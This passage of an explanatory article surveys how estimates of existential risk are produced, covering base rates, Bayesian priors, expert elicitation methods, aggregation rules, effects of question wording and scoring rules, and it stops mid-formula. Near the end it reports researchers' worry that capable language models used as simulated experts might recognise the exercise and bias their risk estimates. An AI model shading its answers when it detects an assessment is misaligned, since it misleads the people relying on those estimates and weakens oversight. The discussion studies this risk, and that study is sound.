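# Expert judgement and sources of evidence in estimates of existential risk

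## Why do estimates of existential risk depend on judgement?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers, physicists, epidemiologists and risk analysts have published probabilities for such an outcome and for events that might cause it, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, climate change and the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that Ord wanted only to convey the right order of magnitude, and that his figure can reasonably be seen as partly guesswork. Most published figures resemble Ord's in this respect, because no one has observed a human extinction and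 people therefore have to judge how likely one is.

### Definitions and thresholds

Definitions of existential risk differ. Nick Bostrom's commonly used definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Pielke (2024) reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the US Congress confined the term to extinction in a 2022 act. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects extinction alone as a definition of existential catastrophe for at least two reasons.

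A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity without causing extinction, and each study sets its own threshold. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, although 10 million people are well under one percent of humanity.

The choice matters a good deal. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for the chance of various disasters before 2100 at three levels of severity. These are some of the median answers:

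| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

At a million deaths, the natural pandemic is six times as likely as the AI disaster. At extinction, the AI disaster is a hundred times as likely as the pandemic. The same people gave both answers on the same occasion, so anyone who quotes "the risk from pandemics" without the threshold has left out most of the content. (The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom dropped blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.)

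A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation has a similar gap. They estimated a 5% chance, over a hundred years, of a nuclear war that could set off a chain of events ending in permanent collapse or extinction. They put the chance of a nuclear war that actually ends that way at 0.005%, a thousand times lower. Both figures appear in a catalogue of estimates that Rowe and Beard (2018) compiled at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*.

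### Why past frequencies cannot settle the matter

Analysts can estimate the probability of a recurring event by counting how often it has happened. In an example from Rowe and Beard's catalogue, about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years give a 4% chance of one in any year. Analysts can't do this for human extinction because it has never happened.

What humanity does have is a long run of years without extinction, and statisticians have formulas for runs of that kind. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, works through a simple one. If a failure has not occurred in *n* periods, its probability per period is roughly

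P = 1/(3*n*).

Human beings have existed for some 200,000 years, so the formula gives about 2 in a million per year, or 0.2% per thousand years. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used a more elaborate calculation to set upper bounds on the annual probability of extinction from natural causes. Baum cites their bound of 7 in 100,000, which is based on how long our species has existed, while ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite their bound of 1 in 870,000, which is based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*. Even these estimates require judgement about whose survival to count and how confident the bound should be.

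One problem with any such count is that only survivors can make it. Suppose that asteroids wipe out the inhabitants of 900 planets in a thousand. Historians on the other hundred will all find no such extinction in their planet's past, just as they would if asteroids had wiped out the inhabitants of only ten. Observers cannot find in their own past any event that would have prevented them from existing, an effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Baum accepts that the simple formula therefore gives too low an estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried several corrections and found that they changed the result little, but Baum does not try to assess this finding.

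His main objection is that the calculation assumes a constant risk. Asteroids may arrive at much the same rate as ever, but the population they would hit now depends on global economic and infrastructure systems that earlier humans did without. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so most of the 200,000 years provide no evidence about whether a civilisation would collapse.

The formula provides almost no information about new hazards. Baum applies it to the 77 years since the first nuclear weapon and gets about 4 in 1,000 per year, more than a thousand times the natural figure. This number is high because the record is short, and the formula would give the same result for any other invention of 1945, harmless or not.

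Analysts can also estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have precedents and multiplying the probabilities of those steps. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this method to estimate the risk that research on transmissible bird flu would start a pandemic. They multiplied the rate of accidental infections in high-containment laboratories by the chance that one infection would spread around the world, and arrived at 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier did the same multiplication in 2015 but reduced both factors to allow for safety measures, and got at most 3 in a trillion. He wrote that he did not know how much one of these measures reduced the risk, and assumed a factor of at least ten. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point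 out that the two results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude although both come from the same simple model. Both calculations used data, but most of the difference between them came from judgement about which data still applied.

### Frequency, belief and calibration

Part of the trouble is that "probability" has two meanings. In the frequentist sense it is a fact about how often something happens over many trials or years. In the Bayesian sense it is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior probability for a hypothesis H and revises it when evidence E arrives, according to Bayes' theorem:

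P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Two people who start with very different estimates of a probability will usually come to agree closely if they see plenty of evidence. Evidence about extinction is scarce, so their estimates stay roughly where they started. The prior, or starting estimate, therefore strongly affects estimates of extinction risk, although it hardly matters in most sciences. Rowe and Beard found that nearly all scholars of existential risk accept the Bayesian sense of probability as a degree of belief, while some people in public health still prefer to define probability by frequency.

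Many estimates combine observed frequencies with judgement. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman calculated the yearly chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would lead to a third world war. He counted three events in 50 years that might have begun such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. One of the three did become the Cuban missile crisis, so he multiplied by a third. Both figures are frequencies, though based on very few events. For the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, he used guesses from people who had taken part in it, which ranged from 1% to 50%. He raised the lower figure to 10% because they had spoken before the West knew about Russian battlefield nuclear weapons. For the chance that the use of one weapon would lead to full-scale war, he again used 10% to 50%, based on the personal estimates of President Kennedy and his defence secretary Robert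 McNamara. Multiplying these figures gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman also used judgement in the initial count, leaving out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, partly to avoid seeming alarmist.

Degrees of belief can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events to which she gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Testing this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Someone who gives a 1% probability to human extinction by 2100 has made only one forecast, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction occurred.

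People can still practise on ordinary questions. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, and they complain that few people who publish existential risk estimates report having done any. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) similarly object that nobody had calibrated the respondents to the 2008 conference survey beforehand. They still used the survey's 2% estimate for extinction by an engineered pandemic as one of three rough approaches, because there was so little else to use.

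### How much of the literature rests on opinion

Beard and colleagues reviewed these estimates. An earlier version of their review, a 2018 working paper, describes how Rowe and Beard collected them. They started from three catalogues: a list of resources on existential risk that Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and an early version of a semi-automated database of publications on the subject. They then followed up citations and talked to colleagues in Cambridge and elsewhere. This method is good for finding numbers that already circulate in the field but less good for sampling everything that volcanologists or epidemiologists have written, which limits what can be concluded from the review's percentages.

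The 2024 reprint mentions 67 claims across 13 kinds of hazard in its highlights and 66 sources in its main text. In 45% of these sources, the estimate came at least partly from somebody's personal opinion, either the author's or another person's, and the source cited no particular model, data or analysis to back that opinion. Every source on AI was of this kind.

If anything, judgement plays a larger role than the 45% figure suggests. Beard and colleagues discuss Hellman's calculation among the models that draw on historical data, although two of its four factors are people's guesses. They discuss Fouchier's estimate in the same part of the review.

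Beard and colleagues published the article online in December 2019 and in a journal issue in 2020, so it describes the literature of that time. For instance, it says that no superforecasters (people chosen for a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions) had attempted to predict human extinction, but some have since done so. The broader finding is less dated. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins wrote in 2025 that researchers must often rely primarily on experts' subjective judgements about entirely unprecedented developments.

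Before the review, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) argued in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* that none of the high estimates of extinction risk then in circulation came from a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues were less critical of the methods, though they thought none was uniquely best. They more sharply criticised researchers in their own field for continuing to repeat poor estimates when better ones existed.

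### Baum's reply and the authors' answer

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in 2020. He praised the review and made three additions, the first of them about severity. The probability of an existential catastrophe from, say, nuclear war is the product of two others:

P = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that the war happens and P₂ the probability that a war, once it happens, is severe enough to cross whatever threshold the author has set. Each needs its own analysis. P₁ is a matter for conventional risk analysis, whereas P₂ depends on how survivors would cope with conditions that no one has lived through.

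P₂ tends to be the factor that depends most on judgement. In another of their three approaches, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from earlier risk assessments a yearly chance of between 0.016% and 0.8% that research on dangerous pathogens would lead to a pandemic. For P₂, they assumed that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe, which they called a conservative guess. This gave a risk of between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year. The result depends on that guess, even though it looks like a measurement. Setting P₂ at one in a hundred would make the estimate a hundred times as high with the same data.

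Baum also noticed that, of the ten methods Beard and colleagues had scored, those that did well on the quality of their results (rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness) tended to do badly on accessibility, which is how easily a small research group can apply the method. He then asked when better analysis is worth the extra effort. If a measure reduces a risk and has no drawback, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. An estimate of the risk matters when it would change a decision, and decision-makers often act without one.

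Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought that their field could easily improve on both sides of it. Their earlier review suggests they meant that authors can, with little extra work, explain the reasoning behind an estimate and state how uncertain it is. Many do not, and Beard and colleagues attributed this to concern for reputation, because admitting uncertainty makes a figure look less credible and showing the reasoning exposes it to criticism. This seems right, but explaining estimates in this way would only make guesses easier to criticise, not supply the missing evidence about P₂.

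They also argued that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement, because people who want different futures will disagree about which losses are drastic. They added that how good an estimate has to be depends on its purpose. The Stern Review of 2006 used a probability of human extinction to help set a discount rate for the economics of climate change, and the astronomer Martin Rees offered his estimate as a warning. Neither figure was meant to help decide how to divide a budget between risks such as pandemics and asteroids.

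### Whose judgement, and published where

Because estimates of existential risk depend on judgement, one dispute is about whether to ask specialists in a hazard, practised forecasters or a wider public, none of whom has seen the event in question.

The other is about publication channels, the routes by which a finding becomes public, and what they show about a claim. Journals and many conferences use peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper and advise an editor or committee, who then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. A preprint is a paper that its authors release before or without peer review. Grey literature consists of the reports and working papers that institutes, companies and governments issue outside journals and academic presses. On forums and blogs, authors usually post directly, and any criticism comes afterwards.

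Settling one dispute does not settle the other. A leading virologist can post a guess on a blog, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported the 2% from an informal conference survey in a peer-reviewed journal. A text can also change between one channel and the next. Rowe and Beard's working paper rated extrapolation from past data high for rigour, but the later article rated it low. Referees, the third author, or second thoughts may have prompted the change. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani as a source for the probability of human extinction, even though Pisani never published it and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online.

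## How is expert judgement turned into a probability?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people chosen for their knowledge. The organisers decide what to tell the experts, what form their answers should take and how to combine them. These choices all affect the final figure. In one experiment, asking the question differently changed answers about extinction by a factor of several hundred thousand.

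### A single reasoned judgement

In the simplest procedure, one expert reads the evidence and writes down a number. Ord's one in six is an example. The estimate's quality depends on that one person, and its usefulness to others depends on how much of the reasoning they can see. Beard and colleagues found that some authors, such as John Halstead on climate change and Clark Chapman on asteroids, present plenty of evidence but have no specific method for turning it into a probability.

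Tonn and Stiefel compared several methods for turning expert judgement into a probability. In one, which they call the whole evidence Bayesian approach, the expert splits the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimates how likely each is to occur and, if it does, how likely it is to end humanity. A reader who disagrees about one threat can change the estimates for that threat and recompute the total.

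In another method, evidential reasoning, the expert states what each piece of evidence contributes by itself. She might decide that human adaptability gives 30% support to our surviving the next thousand years and 10% to our not surviving. The other 60% stays uncommitted because this evidence doesn't settle the question. A formula then combines the contributions of all the evidence. Alternatively, the expert can imagine ways humanity might die out, judge what share of all possible futures each one represents, and continue until she has covered most of them.

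Beard and colleagues found no good example of these methods in the literature on existential risk. Without them, the expert's overconfidence and confirmation bias carry over uncorrected into the estimate. Beard and colleagues think these biases get worse when a person's name is attached to the estimate. A famous name also helps an estimate spread, since people seem readier to accept one well-known person's estimate than a group's estimate that already includes it.

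Sometimes experts won't give a probability. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They had little practice with probabilities, and they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After this they gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought the event impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. None would let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations. Manheim had not published this work when Beard and colleagues described it, so it is hard to tell how much his prompting helped the experts express views they already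 held and how much it gave them new ones.

### Opinion surveys

An opinion survey asks many people the same questions. Respondents give one number per question, usually without having to explain it, and the organisers typically report the median.

The argument for asking many people is that their errors cancel out. Suppose each respondent has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they all judge independently. The majority of 11 respondents will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if all 101 take their opinion from the same book, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as any one of them.

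Independent judgements are hard to get in this field. Researchers often hold their surveys at conferences, where the participants talk to each other. Beard and colleagues suggest anonymous online surveys as a partial remedy, but doubt they would be enough in such close-knit communities. When the members of a group share a bias, adding more members who share it can make the group less accurate.

When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, surveys were the dominant method for predicting existential risk from AI. They thought many of these surveys paid little attention to who took part or to how uncertain the answers were, and made an exception only for the work of Katja Grace and colleagues.

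### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Each expert on a panel answers a series of questions and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to justify it. The experts then answer again. Ideally, their answers move closer together over two or more rounds. The organisers can take the median of the last round.

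Anonymity stops a famous panellist from winning the others over by reputation alone, but some pressure remains. People who dislike standing out can move towards the middle of the summarised answers, while the panellists least willing to revise their answers pull the group towards them. If a panel starts with answers between 0.1% and 10% and ends at 1%, its members may have pooled their knowledge or may have grown tired of writing justifications, and the convergence looks the same either way.

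Existential risk researchers helped to develop the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts receive a question and background material, study it by themselves and give a first estimate in private, often as a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then compare their estimates and debate them directly, without aiming for consensus. Each expert then submits a final estimate anonymously, and the organisers combine these, usually by taking the mean.

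An expert can thus learn from the discussion and still disagree at the end. But open discussion brings back some of the social pressures that Delphi tries to keep out. Beard and colleagues warn that deliberation can push people towards the most extreme views in the group, especially if they start to identify with a political or disciplinary camp. Both procedures also depend on who is invited and need time and a competent facilitator.

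When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk, although Wintle and colleagues had used it to identify emerging issues in biotechnology. Pamlin and Armstrong used workshops and individual judgements for their 2015 report but did not hold repeated rounds of estimates. Beard and colleagues suggested using Delphi or IDEA for any future edition of that report.

### Cooke's classical model

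The procedures described so far usually give good and bad judges equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts receive two sets of questions about quantities: target questions, which the organisers want answered, and seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

For every question, an expert returns three numbers: her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks that the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first number, an even chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The three numbers mark off four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins with probabilities

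p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose that she answers *N* seed questions, and let *s* be the shares of true values that actually fell into each bin. The mismatch between *s* and *p* is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty bin counts as zero. *D* is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert, 2*ND* follows, approximately, a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the p-value

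C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2ND),

the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck.

With ten seed questions, a perfect match is impossible because it would need four and a half true values in each middle bin and half a value in each outer bin. An expert whose true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 comes close. Her *D* is 0.044, 2*ND* is 0.89, and her calibration score is about 0.83. Another expert's true values fall 4, 1, 1, 4, so eight of the ten lie outside the ranges he was 90% sure would contain them. His *D* is 1.36, 2*ND* is 27.3, and his score is about 0.000005. A pattern of 2, 3, 3, 2 would score about 0.10. The chi-square approximation is rough with so few questions, but no refinement would make the first two experts' scores similar.

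Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges. If all ten true values fall in the middle bins, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55, even if the expert's ranges were too wide to be of any use. The model therefore also scores information. For each question, the analyst takes a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and spreads probability over it, often evenly. If rᵢ is the share of this background distribution that falls in the expert's bin *i*, her information score for the question is

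K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, whereas quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 score only 0.04.

The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that her calibration reaches a cutoff α:

w = C × K if C ≥ α, and otherwise w = 0.

The analyst can choose the cutoff that makes the combined answers do best on the seed questions. To answer a target question, the analyst turns each expert's three quantiles into a probability distribution and takes the weighted average of these distributions.

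Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 always gives wide ranges like 10 to 90, and the one with a score of 0.000005 always gives narrow ranges like 40 to 60. Before any cutoff, the first expert's weight is about 0.03 and the second's is about 0.000006. The first counts about 5,000 times as much, even though that expert's answers contain very little information. This is deliberate, and it works because information scores differ by much less than calibration scores can, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by sounding sure.

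Beard and colleagues cite multiple studies in which this method predicted more accurately than simple aggregation. A fair comparison needs cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the combined answers on the rest. Otherwise they would be testing the weights on the same questions they used to choose them. Cross-validation can show that skill carries over from one seed question to another, but not that it carries over to an unprecedented catastrophe. Success in predicting next year's AI milestones might indicate how well someone foresees the long-term future of AI, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out. Scoring forecasts that may never resolve is a problem for every method.

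Cooke's model is also technically difficult to apply to extinction, because it is designed for quantities, such as the number of people who will die in this century's worst pandemic. An analyst could read the probability of extinction off the combined distribution, as the chance that the death toll reaches the whole population. But for any expert who thinks extinction is less than 5% likely, this outcome lies above the 95% quantile, where the expert has given no further numbers, so the shape of the distribution there depends on the analyst's assumptions.

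Structured elicitation is better suited to sea level, which scientists measure all the time. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts how far the ice sheets will raise it as the climate warms. They asked again two years later, without letting the experts consult their first answers. In principle, analysts can give more weight to people whose answers stay the same, on the theory that unstable answers have little evidence behind them. Beard and colleagues object that an expert may also change her answer because she has learnt something since. That objection seems serious in a field where two years of new data should change some experts' estimates.

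Bamber and Aspinall described the experts as "exceedingly uncertain" even on this question. They concluded that elicitation can help to quantify uncertainty but doesn't overcome it. Beard and colleagues see this as a strength in a field where people often overstate their confidence.

Some other ways of weighting experts need no seed questions. Organisers can ask experts to rate each other, though Beard and colleagues think that such ratings often mean little. They can also check whether a person's answers obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake that anybody can detect today. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, report that earlier research made combined judgements more accurate by giving more weight to coherent people. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a person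 who puts the risk at 90% in every decade can still be coherent.

### How the procedures compare

Beard and colleagues rated each family of methods on a four-point scale from very low to high. They called the exercise informal and were less sure of some ratings than others.

| Procedure | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
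| Opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi, IDEA and related methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Cooke's model and other weighting | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |

They wanted researchers on existential risk to use Delphi and related methods much more, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys were common. The ratings support this advice if a team has the time and skills.

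The low marks for Cooke's model seem odd given the evidence that it predicts better than simple averaging. They are low partly because Beard and colleagues were rating methods for use on existential risk, where they doubted that seed questions could test the relevant skill. They also gave a single rating to all forms of weighting, including peer ratings and the weights that forecasting tournaments derive from track records. For Cooke's model by itself, "low" on uncertainty seems harsh, because it is the only one of these procedures that requires every expert to state a range and then checks whether the ranges were well calibrated.

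### From several numbers to one

Any procedure with more than one expert needs a rule for combining their answers, unless the organisers simply publish them all. The choice of rule matters little when experts roughly agree, but on existential risk they often differ by several orders of magnitude.

If five experts give estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is about 12% and the median is 1%. A third way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the five estimates become odds of about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.0102, which converts back to a probability of about 1%.

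Extreme answers affect the three rules very differently. The expert who said 50% contributes ten percentage points of the 12% mean, and without her the mean would be under 3%. If the lowest expert had said one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand, the mean and the median would stay practically the same, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1% to 0.1%. An answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero, whatever the other four experts thought. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which limits the influence of cranks but also of a lone expert who knows something important.

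The right rule for combining the estimates depends on what the decision-maker believes about the experts. If she thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right probability, the mean is her own probability, and the expert with 50% should dominate it. If she thinks all five are estimating the same underlying figure and each is off by some random factor, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. Beard and colleagues mention studies in which rules that gave more weight to outlying opinions did better than simple averages. Alexey Turchin has argued that the median is sometimes the wrong number for safety purposes, and that planners should look at the earliest date at which human-level AI could arrive.

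Medians have another awkward property, which matters for any risk that people estimate in stages. Suppose that three people estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it then causes extinction:

| Person | AI is built | Extinction if it is built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The median estimates for the two stages are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%, but the median of the three people's own overall estimates is 2%. Multiplying the stage medians can therefore give a risk five times as high as asking the same people for the total.

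### How the wording of the question affects the answer

An aggregate forecast depends on how the organisers ask people for their numbers. Evidence for this comes from an experiment in a survey of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than generalist forecasters.) Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the experiment in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

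The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked again. The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

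The two questions differed in format as well as in their examples. The first asked for percentages and the second for odds, as readers pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One reader thought the format explained most of the difference in answers, because people see odds mainly for very rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages mainly for events that could go either way. Another expected the examples to matter more. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it changed both things at once.

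The institute ran a follow-up in which it removed the lowest probabilities from the list. Several respondents then picked the lowest number that remained. Karger suggested that these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may just want to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is much of a measurement, because both are ways of saying "unlikely" on different scales.

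Earlier experiments had suggested that people judge an outcome less likely once they have learnt the probability of each pathway to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of this effect. Organisers who break a catastrophe down into pathways before asking for a total should therefore look at the individual answers as well as the average.

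Well-informed people outside the field are also unsure what counts as a small probability. Karger recalled an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at around 15%.

By September 2024 the institute had not tested whether the new wording would change experts' answers as much as it had changed the public's. One of its employees, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader rightly answered that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new wording lowered experts' answers by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, an estimate of 3% would still fall to 0.005%.

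Nobody can check which wording gives the better answer about extinction, but researchers can test different wordings on rare events whose frequency they roughly know, such as deaths by lightning or under a falling fridge, and see which produces the most accurate estimates. Karger mentioned a project of this kind under Pavel Atanasov, in which some methods had produced more accurate forecasts than others, though with only a few hundred participants so far. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists validating such methods among the institute's research plans.

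Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled the information each participant saw, so they knew the right answer. They found that ordinary people's statistical intuitions could be highly accurate, and that the accuracy depended strongly on the method of elicitation. In one method, participants entered a whole distribution in a graphical interface.

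### Models of AI risk and simulated experts

In some recent work on AI, experts estimate the chances of smaller steps, such as a language model helping a criminal through one stage of a cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on parts of the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

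One method comes from Malcolm Murray and colleagues. The modellers choose a scenario and split it into numbers for how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Historical data supply a baseline without AI. Experts then see how a language model performs on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and estimate how much a model with that performance would change each number. The modellers fit a probability distribution to the experts' answers for each number. A computer draws values from these distributions thousands of times and adds up the results to give a range for the expected damage per year. Barrett and colleagues have applied the method to several types of cyberattack.

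The experts in this procedure have to use benchmark results to judge real attacks, which happen under very different conditions. A benchmark measures performance on fixed tasks in a controlled setting, while a real attacker faces defenders who react. Jackson and colleagues see elicitation partly as a substitute for better tests and warn against relying on it too heavily.

Combining the steps also requires a judgement about how much they depend on each other. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same underlying skill decides all five steps, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Most current models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But dropping the assumption would require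 someone to estimate the correlation between each pair of numbers, which means ten correlations for five numbers and forty-five for ten.

The workshop participants also thought that meaningful estimates require someone who knows both the hazard and current AI, and such people are rare. Some researchers have therefore begun to use simulated experts. They instruct a language model to answer as, say, a specialist in network security, give it the material that a human expert would get, and record its estimates. Murray and colleagues and Barrett and colleagues each tried this alongside human elicitation. Simulated experts are inexpensive, always available, and can complete extra rounds of Delphi.

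The evidence for simulated experts is mixed so far. According to Jackson and colleagues, some recent work found that their risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors, since estimates that are all ten times too high correlate perfectly with the truth. Quarks and colleagues obtained cybersecurity estimates that were coherent and went in plausible directions, but it is not yet known whether the numbers are right. Capstick and colleagues built AutoElicit, a system in which language models supply the prior distributions for a statistical model, and validated it on structured prediction tasks with known outcomes, such as clinical classification. Selby and colleagues, who also elicited priors, found that different language models gave inconsistent answers and that the answers leaned towards situations well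 represented in the training data. Expert personas improved the results.

Nobody has validated the final output of these risk models for catastrophes, because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, reports of damage vary so much between sources that it is hard to test a model against past attacks. Modellers can still find out where a bad guess would matter most by varying each input and seeing how much the result changes, but they can't use this method to check whether the inputs are accurate.

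Simulating experts with a language model is often circular, because the model estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such an exercise and bias their answers. They recommend human oversight and a structured process like the one used with human experts. But a structured process can't make fifty personas independent if a single language model plays them all, because they share its training data.

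## How can a forecast of extinction be scored?

Organisers who ask forecasters for probabilities need a score to judge how good each forecast is or to reward careful work. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict events such as elections or oil prices, usually base the score on what happened. This works badly for extinction because the usual score hardly distinguishes one small probability from another, and because nobody would be alive to receive a score if extinction happened. Researchers have therefore proposed scores based on other people's forecasts or on events in the near future.

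### The Brier score and small probabilities

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the standard measure in 1950. For a forecast *f* of a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

B = (f − x)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has a true probability *p*, the expected score is

E(B) = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

A forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

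Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Her estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but the error adds only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081 to her expected Brier score, which would have been 0.0099 even with a correct forecast. Saying 49.1% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount.

Luck easily hides a difference of this size. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% beats a forecast of 1% by about 0.0001. When it does happen, the 0.1% forecast loses by about 0.018, which cancels the gains from 180 non-events. But if the two forecasters are scored on 100 independent events, each with a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better score despite being less accurate.

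*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic rule instead. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% lowers the score by 0.014 on average, nearly 90 times as much as forecasting 49.1% when the true probability is 50%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset.

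The logarithmic rule improves the incentive but can't supply missing evidence. After *n* independent cases without the event, the evidence favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of

(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ.

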